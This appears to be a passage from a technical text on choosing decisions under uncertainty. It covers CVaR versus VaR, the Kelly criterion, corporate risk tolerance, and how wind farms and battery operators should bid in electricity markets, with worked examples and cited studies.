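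VaR can also discourage diversification. Suppose a lender has $200 to lend, and each of two borrowers has an independent 4% chance of repaying nothing. If the lender lends it all to one borrower, the chance of no loss is 96%, so the 95% VaR is zero. If each borrower gets $100, the chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, and the VaR rises to $100. CVaR ranks the two plans the other way. With one borrower, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of a 4% chance of losing $200 and a 1% chance of losing nothing, which averages $160. With two borrowers, the average is about $103. Combining two portfolios can produce a VaR greater than the sum of their separate VaRs, which cannot happen with CVaR.

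### Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula

CVaR looks awkward to minimise, because which outcomes are the worst 5% depends on the decision. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way round this:

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − β) }.

To see why it works, suppose we set aside t dollars to cover the loss. Each dollar set aside costs $1, and at β = 95%, each dollar of loss beyond t costs 1/0.05 = $20. This is a newsvendor problem with a shortage cost of $20 − $1 = $19 and a surplus cost of $1, so the best t is the 95% quantile of the loss, which is the VaR. At this t, dividing the expected excess by 5% gives the average excess in the worst 5% of outcomes. Adding t gives the average loss in those outcomes, which is the CVaR.

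In the depot example, with morning vans at $300, booking two vans costs $200 with a probability of 75% and $500 with a probability of 25%. At β = 50% the VaR is $200, and the formula gives 200 + (0.25 × 300)/0.5 = $350. This is the average of the worst 50% of outcomes, half of which cost $500 and half $200. Booking three vans always costs $300, so a depot that judges bookings by the worst half of outcomes should book three, although two are cheaper on average. The calculation splits the probability of the $200 outcome between the better and worse halves. The 1999 derivation assumes smooth distributions, which do not require such a split, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the method to scenarios.

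The formula is useful mainly because a program can choose x and t together. With N equally likely scenarios, it minimises

t + (u₁ + … + u_N)/((1 − β)N)

subject to uᵢ ≥ f(x, ξᵢ) − t and uᵢ ≥ 0 for every scenario i. Each uᵢ ends up equal to the loss beyond t in that scenario, or zero if there is none. If cost and constraints are linear in x, this is a linear program, and if they are only convex, the problem remains convex. Minimising VaR over the same scenarios is much harder. *On the Global Minimization of the Value-at-Risk* turns it into a linear program with complementarity constraints, which require one of two quantities to be zero without fixing which one.

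*Scen-Opt* (2026) uses the linear program for a pension fund that divides its money among eight exchange-traded funds. Each of 1,255 past trading days is one scenario. The program took 22 seconds to find a portfolio with a 95% CVaR of 1.20% a day. The estimated risk of any portfolio depends on its worst 5% of days, which here is about 63 days. A forecaster who supplies scenarios for this purpose therefore has to estimate the tail accurately from few observations.

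CVaR is also the highest expected loss that an opponent could cause by changing the probabilities, if the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/(1 − β), which is 20 at the 95% level. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) states this formally. For the smelter, the opponent would always shift probability towards high prices, so the owner could plan with a pessimistic price of $80 instead of the mean and get the right decision. An investor choosing among several shares can't use one pessimistic forecast in this way, because the opponent would pick different scenarios for each portfolio.

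### Choosing between two investments

An investor with $100,000 can choose A, which returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, or B, which returns 4% with a standard deviation of 3%. Both returns are normally distributed. For a normal loss, Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give

CVaR = mean loss + σ × (height of the standard normal curve at its β quantile)/(1 − β).

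At the 95% level the height is 0.103, so the CVaR is the mean loss plus 0.103/0.05 = 2.06 standard deviations.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 5% | 4% |
| Standard deviation | 10% | 3% |
| 95% VaR of loss | 11.4% | 0.9% |
| 95% CVaR of loss | 15.6% | 2.2% |

The plug-in decision is A, because its mean return is higher. An investor who minimises the 95% CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, chooses B. The CVaR level hardly matters here, since A has the lower CVaR only if the average covers at least the worst 93% of outcomes.

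If the investor can divide the money, the best mix depends on the correlation between the two returns. With a share w in A, the mean return is 4 + w percent and the variance is

100w² + 9(1 − w)² + 60ρw(1 − w),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation. Minimising the 95% CVaR gives:

| Correlation | Best share in A | Mean return | Standard deviation | 95% CVaR of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 4.00% | 3.00% | 2.19% |
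| 0 | 9.5% | 4.10% | 2.88% | 1.84% |
| −0.5 | 18.0% | 4.18% | 2.21% | 0.37% |
| −1 | 23.1% | 4.23% | 0% | −4.23% |

At any correlation below about 0.35, adding a little of the riskier investment makes the portfolio safer and raises its mean return. In the last row, the two risks cancel exactly and the investor earns 4.23% for certain. Separate forecasts of A and B, even perfect ones, would not be enough to choose among these mixes because they omit the correlation.

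With normal returns, the means, standard deviations and correlations are enough to choose a portfolio. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising CVaR, VaR or variance then gives the same portfolio, provided that β is at least 50% and the best portfolio's mean return is exactly the minimum the investor requires. With the mean fixed, all three measures depend only on the portfolio's standard deviation, σ.

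They used this result to test the linear program on a choice among the S&P 500 index, US government bonds and shares in small companies. The exact optimum was 45%, 12% and 43%. With 5,000 random scenarios and β = 99%, the program gave 64%, 4% and 32%, yet its estimate of the minimum CVaR was only about 1% too low. The scenarios came from the correct distribution, so sampling alone caused the difference. Rockafellar and Uryasev suggest that CVaR changes little as the portfolio moves away from the optimum, in which case a portfolio with very different holdings can be almost as safe as the best one.

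### Concave utility

Economists usually represent caution with a utility function U, which gives the value of each level of wealth. The decision-maker maximises E[U(wealth)]. If U is concave, an extra dollar is worth less the more wealth the decision-maker has, so a gain of $10,000 does not make up for an equally likely loss of $10,000. Even if wealth is linear in ξ, U(wealth) is curved in ξ, and the Jensen gap differs between a safe decision and a risky one.

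For small risks, the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that is as good as the gamble, is approximately

μ − σ²/(2τ),

where τ (tau) is the person's *risk tolerance*. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, describes it as roughly the amount r at which someone is indifferent to an even chance of winning r or losing r/2.

The formula is exact when returns are normally distributed and the investor has an exponential utility function, which means their risk tolerance is the same at every level of wealth. Such an investor prefers A to B if τ is above $45,500. Anyone with that much risk tolerance would also accept an even chance of winning $45,500 or losing $22,750. An investor at the threshold is indifferent between A and B but would do better to put half the money in each, whatever the correlation, so comparing only A and B can miss the best decision.

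### The Kelly criterion

A logarithmic utility function has a justification that does not depend on how anyone feels about risk. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and bets at even odds. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. If the gambler bets a fraction ℓ of their capital every time, W wins and N − W losses multiply the capital by

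(1 + ℓ)^W × (1 − ℓ)^(N − W).

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average growth per bet approaches q·log(1 + ℓ) + p·log(1 − ℓ), which is highest when ℓ = q − p. If the tips are right 60% of the time, the gambler should bet 20% of their capital each time, and their capital grows by about 2% per bet on average. Betting everything each time maximises expected wealth but leaves the gambler only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

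The same criterion produces the 46.5% deposit in the earlier example from Schutte and colleagues, which they base on work by Kibzun and Kan. If x is the share of money in the bank at 5% and ξ the return on shares, each dollar grows in a year to

W = 1 + 0.05x + ξ(1 − x).

W is equally likely to be anywhere between l = 1.05x, if the shares lose everything, and h = 2.7 − 1.65x, if they gain 170%. The average natural logarithm of such a quantity is

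E[log W] = (h·log h − l·log l)/(h − l) − 1.

With no deposit, l is zero and h is 2.7, so the result is log 2.7 − 1, or −0.0067. At x = 0.465, l is 0.488 and h is 1.933, and the result is 0.124, the highest possible.

| Share on deposit | Mean return in one year | Expected log growth | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plug-in) | 35% | −0.0067 | −0.7% |
| 46.5% (optimum) | 21% | 0.124 | 13.2% |
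| 100% | 5% | 0.049 | 5% |

The plug-in investor's expected wealth grows by 35% a year, but only because of enormous fortunes that become less and less likely. Over a long enough period, the investor is almost certain to lose nearly everything.

An investor who assumes a single return for shares cannot find this mix. Wealth is then linear in x, so its logarithm is highest at one end, unless the assumed return is exactly 5% and every mix looks equally good. A more pessimistic forecast can only move the investor from one extreme to the other.

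The logarithm is the right objective here because the investor reinvests everything. Kelly says a gambler who may bet only a dollar a week, and may not reinvest the winnings, should instead maximise expected winnings on each bet, because the results add up instead of multiplying. He also concedes that if someone who reinvests stops after a fixed number of rounds, the best strategy depends on how that person values being rich or broke.

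### When caution changes nothing

A cautious decision-maker and a risk-neutral one agree if one option is better in every scenario. For example, if two funds hold the same shares, the one with the lower fee is better by expected return, by CVaR and by any utility function that rises with wealth. They can also agree when neither option is better in every scenario. If returns are normal, every risk-averse investor prefers an investment with a higher mean and a lower standard deviation. The choice between A and B can depend on how cautious the decision-maker is, because A has the higher mean and the higher risk.

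Caution also makes no difference if every option carries the same risk. Suppose a company with uncertain sales must choose between two cleaning contractors at fixed prices. Its loss is g(x) + h(ξ), where g(x) is the contractor's price and h(ξ) is the loss from everything else. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the CVaR, so the company should choose the cheaper contractor however much it fears a bad year.

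Even when the options differ in risk, a large background risk can bring the cautious decision close to the risk-neutral one. Suppose the investor choosing between A and B also owns a business whose profits are normally distributed and independent of both investments. Variances of independent risks add, so if the business has a standard deviation of $30,000, the total standard deviation is $30,150 with B and $31,620 with A. B still gives the lower 95% CVaR for the investor's total wealth, but only by about $2,000, compared with $13,400 without the business. Once the standard deviation of the business exceeds about $94,000, A gives the lower CVaR. An investor who cares about the CVaR of total wealth can therefore make the wrong choice by judging each investment by its own CVaR.

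### Should a large firm be risk-neutral?

The usual argument that a firm making many small decisions should ignore their individual risks relies on the same arithmetic. Suppose the firm makes n independent $100,000 choices between A and B. Expected profit grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. In thousands of dollars, the 95% CVaR of the total loss is −5n + 20.6√n for always choosing A and −4n + 6.2√n for always choosing B. Always choosing A is better once there are at least 209 choices. With 400 choices, always choosing A earns an average of $1.59 million in the worst 5% of outcomes, compared with $1.48 million for B. A manager who judged each choice separately by its CVaR would pick B every time and give up $400,000 of expected profit.

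This result depends heavily on the investments being independent, because even a weak shared influence, such as the state of the economy, does not average out. If every pair of investments had a correlation of just 0.005, always choosing B would give the lower CVaR no matter how many choices the firm made.

Smith also argues for risk neutrality on the grounds that each shareholder bears only a small part of a company's loss. A shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 who owns $10,000 of a $10 billion company bears one millionth of any loss, and would want the company to act with a risk tolerance of $100 billion. Smith calculates that a company whose shareholders have no more than 5% of their wealth in it should have a risk tolerance at least equal to its market value. The argument covers only risks unrelated to the shareholders' other wealth. Shareholders cannot diversify away the risk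 of a general recession, and finance theory accounts for that by discounting the affected profits at a higher rate.

Consultants who interview executives have recommended much lower figures. *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) applies three of their rules of thumb to ExxonMobil's 2005 accounts. The rules set risk tolerance at a fifth of market value ($70.4 billion), a sixth of book value ($18.5 billion) or, for exploration units, a quarter of the exploration budget ($241 million). For a project whose profit has a standard deviation of $100 million, the formula σ²/(2τ) gives deductions of about $71,000, $270,000 and $21 million, respectively. With either of the first two risk tolerances, the company would almost always make the same decision as a risk-neutral one. An exploration unit that followed the budget rule would turn down many profitable wells.

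Defenders of corporate caution point to costs that a simple profit forecast leaves out. A company close to bankruptcy may lose customers, suppliers and staff even if it survives. One that runs short of cash may have to borrow on bad terms or cancel good projects. Bickel estimated that each of these costs would justify relatively little caution for large public companies.

Executive pay justified more risk aversion. Shareholders tie a chief executive's pay to results to encourage effort, but a risk-averse executive wants more money in return for an uncertain income. Risk therefore costs shareholders money even if they are risk-neutral themselves. In Bickel's simplified model, the company should act as if its risk tolerance were the executive's own tolerance divided by the executive's share of the results. An executive with a tolerance of $10 million who gains or loses $3.25 for every $1,000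 of shareholder value would imply a risk tolerance of about $3 billion for the company. The model's results for oil, drug and chemical companies gave some support to the rule that a company's risk tolerance should be a fifth of its market value, but for some companies the model gave a tolerance of around five times market value.

Smith replies that managers have a legal duty to put shareholders' interests ahead of their own. Bickel answers that shareholders cannot fully observe what managers do and so have to pay for performance, regardless of the law.

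The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Bickel treats a corporate utility function as a shortcut for costs that the model omits. A firm that can estimate the cost of financial distress can add it to f and minimise expected cost. It still needs the full distribution, because distress costs arise only in bad outcomes, but it does not need a separate allowance for risk, which would count the same risk twice.

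Another kind of double counting can occur when the forecast itself reflects risk aversion. *A View Inside Corporate Risk Management*, a survey of the managers who make hedging decisions, found that executives' personal risk aversion is a key factor in how much their companies hedge. Risk-averse executives were also more likely to estimate risks with distributions that give extreme outcomes higher probability. If a company then applies a cautious objective to such a forecast, its decision may be more cautious than anyone intended.

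## Electricity trading: how market rules decide which forecast is needed

A wind farm sells most of its power before anyone knows how hard the wind will blow. How much it should offer depends on the forecast and on how the market charges for forecast errors. With the same weather forecast and the same prices, the best offer can be zero under one rule and 35 megawatt-hours (MWh) under another.

### Selling power a day ahead

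In most EU countries, producers and buyers trade electricity in an auction that closes at noon and covers each hour of the following day. The auction sets one price per hour, which every successful seller receives. Wind turbines cost almost nothing to run, so a wind farm can offer its power at a price of zero and will normally sell it. The wind farm only has to decide how much power to offer.

A farm that sells 50 MWh and produces 40 has an *imbalance*, here a shortfall of 10 MWh. The grid operator must keep supply equal to demand at every moment, so it pays other producers to fill the gap, then charges the farm a balancing price. This price is normally above the day-ahead price when the whole system is short of power and below it when the system has a surplus. Farms can also trade during the day as their forecasts improve, but the examples below leave that out.

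*Distributionally Robust Trading Strategies for Renewable Energy Producers* (Pinson, 2022) describes two ways of settling imbalances. Under *one-price settlement*, everyone pays or receives the balancing price for every imbalance. Under *two-price settlement*, the balancing price applies only to imbalances that worsen the system's imbalance, and the day-ahead price applies to those that reduce it.

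Suppose a farm sells power at a day-ahead price of €60/MWh and delivers 10 MWh less than it sold. It has already received €600 for the missing power. If the system is also short and the balancing price is €90/MWh, the farm pays €900 under either rule. If the system has a surplus and the balancing price is €50/MWh, the farm pays €500 under the one-price rule and makes €100 on the shortfall. Under the two-price rule, it pays €600 and makes nothing.

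### One price: all or nothing

Take a 100 MW wind farm and one hour of tomorrow. Its output W is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80 MWh, so the mean is 50. Write y for the offer, D for the day-ahead price and B for the balancing price. Under one-price settlement, the revenue is

D·y + B·(W − y) = (D − B)·y + B·W.

The expected revenue is therefore

(E[D] − E[B])·y + E[B·W].

The last term does not contain y. A risk-neutral farm that is too small to affect prices (a *price-taker*) should offer its full 100 MWh if it expects the day-ahead price to be higher than the balancing price, and nothing if it expects the balancing price to be higher. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*.

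The farm needs only the expected price difference to choose its offer, and the wind forecast doesn't affect the choice. Windy hours may well bring low balancing prices, because other wind farms also produce more than they sold. That correlation lowers E[B·W], but by the same amount for every offer. The wind farm therefore doesn't need to know the covariance of price and quantity, unlike the grower who was deciding whether to accept a fixed sum for a harvest.

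Suppose the day-ahead price is €60, and the balancing price is equally likely to be €90, if the system is short, or €50, if it has a surplus. The mean balancing price is €70, so the farm should offer nothing day-ahead and sell its entire output at the balancing price. If the mean were €55, the farm should offer 100 MWh, even though it can produce at most 80.

### Two prices: the 25% quantile

Under two-price settlement, a shortfall costs the farm an extra €30 per MWh if the system is short and nothing extra otherwise. A surplus earns €10 less than the day-ahead price if the system has a surplus, and the full day-ahead price otherwise. Each case has a probability of one half, so the expected penalties are €15 per MWh for a shortfall and €5 for a surplus. With these averages, expected revenue is the mean of

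60·W − 15 × max(y − W, 0) − 5 × max(W − y, 0).

The farm cannot influence the first term. The other two together form a newsvendor cost, in which offering one unit too many costs €15 and one too few costs €5. The best offer is the 25% quantile of output (5/(5 + 15) = 0.25), which is 35 MWh. Muñoz, Pinson and Kazempour (2022) trace the quantile rule to work by Bremnes in 2004 and by Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis in 2007, who recognised the wind farm's problem as a newsvendor problem.

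If balancing prices are independent of the farm's output, the expected revenues are:

| Offer (MWh) | One price | Two prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €3,500 | €2,750 |
| 35 | €3,150 | €2,887.50 |
| 50 (mean) | €3,000 | €2,850 |
| 100 | €2,500 | €2,250 |

Under two-price rules, offering the best quantity instead of the mean adds €37.50 an hour. That is a quarter of the expected penalties but only 1.3% of revenue.

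The average penalties are enough here because each penalty is multiplied by the size of the imbalance, but this again requires the penalties to be independent of the farm's output. If most wind farms misjudge the same weather, the system will tend to be short when this farm is. In the extreme case where the system is short whenever the farm's output is below 50 MWh and has a surplus otherwise, the best offer falls from 35 to 30 MWh, even though the average penalties haven't changed. Pinson assumes independence because many things besides wind affect the system's balance, but this reasoning is less convincing where wind supplies much of the power.

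The size of the penalties matters as well as their frequency. Pinson's formal version of the problem divides each hour's loss by that hour's penalty, so only the frequencies remain. In this example it would give the 50% quantile, because the system is short half the time, but that is correct only if both penalties are equally large when they apply. For practical use, Pinson suggests averaging past penalties as well as counting how often each one applied, which avoids the problem if the farm uses the ratio of the averages.

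Defenders of the two-price rule say that it encourages honest offers, because no producer can gain from an imbalance. An honest offer can still differ from the mean forecast, as the 35 MWh offer shows. Defenders of the one-price rule answer that paying producers for helpful imbalances brings the system back into balance. According to Pinson, most electricity markets have moved to the one-price rule but may move back, depending on how traders behave.

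The rules also determine whether neighbouring wind farms gain from selling together. Under one price, two farms too small to affect prices earn the same total whether they sell together or separately, because their revenue is a sum of prices times quantities. Under two prices, selling together lets one farm's surplus cancel another's shortfall before any penalty applies. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (Wen and Pinson, 2025) applies an older result on inventory held in several places, which implies that pooling never raises the expected penalties. Two farms like the one above, with independent outputs, should offer about 82 MWh together instead of 35 each, which reduces their expected penalties from €225 to about €159 an hour. Calculating the joint offer requires the distribution of their combined output, which separate forecasts for each farm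 do not provide.

### A limit on the imbalance

Offering everything or nothing exposes the farm to large losses if its price forecast is wrong, and balancing prices are very hard to forecast a day ahead. Bruninx and colleagues therefore add a limit on the expected squared imbalance:

E[(W − y)²] ≤ α.

The squared miss splits into two parts, as it did for quadratic costs. With mean output μ and variance σ², the limit becomes

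(y − μ)² + σ² ≤ α,

so the offer may differ from the mean by at most √(α − σ²). The objective is still linear, so the farm goes as far as the limit allows in whichever direction the expected prices favour.

When the squared miss was the objective, σ² made no difference because it was the same for every decision. When the squared miss is constrained, σ² uses up part of the allowance, α. The variance of the example farm's output is 300, so if α is 400, the farm may deviate from the average forecast by 10 MWh and should offer 40. If tomorrow's output were equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 65 MWh, the variance would be 75 and the farm could deviate by 18 MWh. If α is below 300, no offer satisfies the limit when the variance is 300.

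Bruninx and colleagues used data from the Belgian market and a large North Sea wind farm for the first half of 2024 to test five limits. At one extreme, the farm always offered its mean forecast, and at the other it offered all or nothing. The remaining limits were 25%, 50% and 75% of the way between them. The wind forecasts came from a model trained on 2023 data. The test used actual prices instead of forecasts, so its profits are higher than a real trader could expect.

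They first assumed that the farm's offers had no effect on balancing prices. Profit rose steadily as the limit was loosened, which is what the linear formula predicts. They then recalculated the balancing price for each period from other producers' offers to supply more or less power. The all-or-nothing strategy now lost a substantial amount of money over the half-year, even though the farm knew the original prices in advance. The strategy with the 25% limit still earned more than offering the mean.

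The farm was too big for the market it was speculating in. Belgian offshore wind farms have capacities above 100 MW, while the whole system's imbalance was between −100 and 100 MW in almost 58% of cases. A farm that correctly predicts a shortage and withholds all its power from the day-ahead auction can turn the shortage into a surplus, and then sell at a low price instead of a high one. The recalculation ignored balancing power from other countries. Belgium has begun to share more of this power, so the effect could be smaller today.

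### How the linear argument breaks down

The all-or-nothing result depends on B staying the same whatever the farm offers. Suppose instead that each MWh of surplus the farm delivers lowers the balancing price by €0.50, and each MWh of shortfall raises it by the same amount. If B₀ is the balancing price without the farm's imbalance, revenue becomes

60·W + (B₀ − 60)(W − y) − 0.5(W − y)².

The last term is curved in y. With a mean B₀ of €70 and the original output forecast, offering nothing now earns €2,100 on average, offering the mean of 50 MWh earns €2,850, and the best offer of 40 MWh earns €2,900. As in the Belgian test, a moderate deviation from the mean is better than the mean itself, and the extreme is much worse.

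The farm now also needs a different forecast. The extra term is a squared miss, so certainty equivalence applies, and the farm needs to forecast its mean output but not the spread. It must also know how strongly the price responds to its imbalance. If the price jumps when the system switches from shortage to surplus, as it can in Belgium, marginal revenue is no longer a straight line. The farm then needs the probability that it will cause a switch, which depends on the joint distribution of its own output and the rest of the system's imbalance.

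In this example, the limit of α = 400 gives the right offer, 40 MWh. It works as a rough substitute for the missing price effect because both involve the squared imbalance. But on the more predictable day, with a variance of 75, the same limit lets the farm deviate from the mean by 18 MWh, while the best deviation is still 10 MWh. The gain over offering the mean falls from €50 to about €18. A farm that mainly wants to avoid moving the price would do better to include the price effect in its revenue formula.

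Large traders can move the day-ahead price too. *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer* (Singhal, Fochesato et al., 2025) simulates a trader who sells the output of all the wind turbines in one of Germany's four grid regions, about 20,000 MW of capacity. Each extra MWh this trader sells lowers the price of all its other sales, so the extra MWh earns the market price minus that loss. If the trader is selling 5,000 MWh and one more MWh lowers the price by €0.002, the extra MWh earns €10 less than the market price.

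Such a trader cannot rely on a single predictive distribution of prices, because each offer produces a different one. Singhal and colleagues use an algorithm that tries offers in different market conditions and learns which ones earn the most. In a simulation of 15,252 hourly auctions from July 2022 to March 2024, it earned less than offering the forecast at first, while it was experimenting, but more by the end. The simulation assumed that other traders did not react. Small wind farms can also face this problem, because if hundreds of them follow the same price forecast and all withhold their power, together they have the effect of a large one.

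### A battery that buys and sells

A battery operator can buy power in a cheap hour and sell it in an expensive one (*arbitrage*). Suppose the operator submits unconditional bids, which the auction accepts at any price. A battery that stores 1 MWh without losses then earns P_s − P_b by buying at price P_b and selling at price P_s. The expected profit is the difference between the mean prices, μ_s − μ_b, regardless of the shape of the price distributions or how prices in the two hours are related. A risk-neutral operator therefore needs only the mean price for each of the day's 24 hours, and chooses the pair of hours with the largest difference.

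An operator who looks at CVaR, the average result in the worst cases, also needs to know how much the difference between the two prices varies. Real batteries lose energy both when charging and when discharging. Let q_b be the amount bought and q_s the amount sold, so that the profit is

R = q_s·P_s − q_b·P_b.

Subtracting the mean leaves

R − E[R] = q_s(P_s − μ_s) − q_b(P_b − μ_b).

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a product with a minus sign. Taking the average gives the variance:

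Var(R) = q_s²σ_s² + q_b²σ_b² − 2q_s·q_b·ρσ_sσ_b,

where ρ is the correlation between the two prices. In Hirsch and Ziel (2026), *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, the last term has a plus sign in one formula and a minus sign in another. The minus sign is correct. A cold, windless day raises prices in every hour, so the operator pays more for the power but also sells it for more.

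Suppose the night price has a mean of €60, the evening price has a mean of €100, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €20, and the battery has no losses.

| Correlation | Mean profit | Standard deviation | Average profit in worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €40 | €28.3 | −€18.3 |
| 0.4 | €40 | €21.9 | −€5.2 |
| 0.8 | €40 | €12.6 | €13.9 |

An operator who minimises the 95% CVaR of the loss would leave the battery idle in the first two cases and trade in the third. The forecast for each hour is the same in all three cases, so even perfect hourly distributions would not be enough to decide whether to trade.

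The correlation can also change which hours are best. If the evening price has a correlation of 0.2 with the night price, and the afternoon price has a mean of €95, the same standard deviation as the evening price and a correlation of 0.9 with the night price, a risk-neutral operator should still sell in the evening. The cautious operator should sell in the afternoon, because the worst 5% of outcomes then average a profit of about €17, compared with a loss of about €12 in the evening.

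### Limit orders and exaggerated uncertainty

Researchers often test probabilistic price forecasts by using them to trade with a battery, reasoning that better forecasts should earn more money. Many of these studies use *limit orders*, which the market accepts only at a stated price or better. The operator uses the median forecasts to choose a cheap hour for buying and an expensive hour for selling, then sets the limits from the quantiles. For example, the buying limit might be the 80% quantile of the price in the cheap hour, and the selling limit the 20% quantile in the expensive hour. In the version that Hirsch and Ziel analyse, either both orders go through or neither does.

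They prove that a forecaster can sometimes earn more under this scheme by exaggerating the uncertainty. In one simulation, prices are normally distributed with means of €50 and €100 and a standard deviation of €10. If the two prices are independent and the forecaster reports the true distribution, both orders go through 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The average profit per completed trade is about €57, so the expected profit is €36.50. A forecaster who reports double the true standard deviation sets looser limits, which both prices meet 91% of the time. The average profit per completed trade falls to €52, but the expected profit rises to about €47.30.

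Exaggeration raises profit here because the trading rule suits these prices poorly. Buying at €50 and selling at €100 is nearly always profitable, so the operator should accept any price and earn €50 on average. The honest forecaster's tight limits exclude some of these good trades. When the price difference is small and prices are volatile, looser limits can let through losing trades, and exaggeration then lowers profit. A study that ranks forecasts by profit may therefore be measuring how well each forecaster's errors compensate for the rule.

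Limit orders of this kind earn less when prices in different hours rise and fall together. The buying order fails on days of high prices and the selling order on days of low prices. If all prices move together, the two orders never fail on the same day, so the chance that both go through falls from 64% to 60%. The same correlation makes unconditional trades safer.

### Trading profit as a test of forecasts

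Statisticians judge probabilistic forecasts with *scoring rules*, which score each forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. Trading profit with limit orders is not even proper. If a risk-neutral operator places unconditional bids, trading profit is proper, because nobody can expect to earn more than a forecaster who knows the true distribution. But it is not strictly proper, because many wrong forecasts lead to the same trade as the true distribution.

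Suppose mean prices over four hours are €40, €50, €80 and €100, and a forecaster predicts €40, €95, €45 and €100, which is badly wrong for the middle two hours. A lossless battery that can charge or discharge fully in an hour, and is limited to one cycle, still buys in the first hour and sells in the last. It earns €60 per MWh, the most possible. With the correct means, a battery that needs two hours to charge and two to discharge buys in the first two hours, sells in the last two and earns €45. With the wrong forecast, it buys in the first and third hours, sells in the second and fourth, and earns €15. Testing only the first battery would make both forecasts look perfect.

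This weakness matters less to an operator who will trade the same battery in the same way for years, because errors in hours that never affect the operator's decisions are harmless. Hirsch and Ziel's warning applies mainly to choosing a general-purpose forecast based on results from one simplified battery.

Hirsch and Ziel's case study covers the German day-ahead market from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023, with a 10 MWh battery and seven forecasting models. Three of the models gave identical distributions for each hour and differed only in how they related the hours to one another. Risk-neutral trading earned the most with these three models. Hirsch and Ziel note that a risk-neutral operator gains nothing from the probabilistic part of a forecast, since only the means affect the trades.

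Ranking the forecasts by total profit was misleading when operators optimized CVaR, which here measures the worst 10% of outcomes. The table shows results for these operators, using a battery that charges in one hour and completes one cycle a day. The *continuous ranked probability score* measures the error of the whole forecast distribution for each hour, and lower is better. The last column shows how often the day's profit fell below a level it should miss on only 10% of days, according to the forecast.

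| Forecast | Score | Days below the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of past days | 56.3 | 7% |
| Regression plus resampled past errors | 13.5 | 32% |
| Detailed model, hours independent | 10.8 | 24% |
| Detailed model, hours correlated | 10.8 | 19% |

The regression model in the second row earned the highest total profit, although it underestimated the risk more than the other three. This is probably because a CVaR objective gives up some average profit for protection against large losses, so an operator whose forecast understates the risk takes less protection and earns more on average. Ranking the forecasts by total profit then favours the one whose decisions least reflect the operator's chosen balance between profit and risk.

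The last two rows use the same hourly distributions, so the difference between them shows the effect of correlation. Accounting for correlation lowered the failure rate from 24% to 19%, which is still almost twice the target.

Hirsch and Ziel also compared batteries limited to one purchase and one sale with batteries allowed to spread their trades over up to 24 hours. When the goal was expected profit, both earned exactly the same, because the best plan under a linear objective is to trade everything in the best pair of hours. When the goal was CVaR, spreading the trades raised profits, most of all with the random sample of past days and with the detailed model that treated hours as independent. The common simplified test, with one purchase and one sale, therefore makes modelling the correlation between hours look more important than it is, because it rules out reducing risk by spreading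 trades.

### Why another study found gains

*From electricity prices to profits* (Weron and Maciejowska, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about probabilistic forecasts. It simulated a 1 MWh battery on the German and Spanish day-ahead markets from 2022 to 2024, with and without an operating cost of €40 per MWh, roughly the average grid fee for energy-intensive German industry. An operator with a probabilistic forecast chose the pair of hours with the highest median profit, and traded only if the predicted probability of a loss was below a chosen threshold. This operator was compared with one who had a point forecast and traded unless the predicted profit was negative.

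The table gives profits as a percentage of what an operator with perfect knowledge of prices would have earned.

| Forecast | Germany, no cost | Germany, €40 | Spain, no cost | Spain, €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 90.4 | 83.0 | 87.6 | 61.4 |
| Point forecast plus its past errors | 90.0 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 64.1 |
| Separate hourly distributions | 88.6 | 81.0 | 84.7 | 61.6 |
| Averaged scenarios for the whole day | 90.9 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 67.0 |

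Without operating costs, the probabilistic forecasts brought no clear gain, which agrees with Hirsch and Ziel. With the €40 cost, the averaged scenarios earned 2.5 percentage points more than the point forecast in Germany and 5.5 more in Spain. These gains are about 3% and 9% of the point forecast's profit, or roughly €1,600 and €1,400 over three years.

Operating costs matter because they increase the number of days when it is better not to trade. Without them, an operator who knew all prices in advance would trade on more than 99% of days, so there is little to gain from knowing when not to trade. Operating costs reduce that share to 80% of days in Germany and 57% in Spain. The point forecast led to trades on 92% of days in Germany and 75% in Spain, while the averaged scenarios led to trades on 81% and 63%.

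But even with a cost, a risk-neutral operator who must decide in advance needs only correct mean prices, not the full distribution. The problem is still linear, because the operator should trade if the expected profit after the cost is above zero. The gains must therefore come from something other than the cost, and there are at least two possible sources.

The averaged scenarios also contained a better central forecast. They combined models fitted to periods of different lengths, while the point forecast used a single year. The method in the second row of the table removes this difference by adding the model's past errors, which average zero, to the same point forecast. It beats the point forecast by only 0.7 percentage points in Germany and 2.6 in Spain, so more than half of the total gain seems to come from better forecasts of the level of prices.

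The other is the threshold. Weron and Maciejowska report the results for whichever threshold earned the most over the test period, which no operator could have known in advance. The point forecast had no adjustable threshold. With the €40 cost, the best thresholds for the scenario forecasts were mostly 30% or 40%, so the operator stayed idle on some days when a profit was more likely than a loss.

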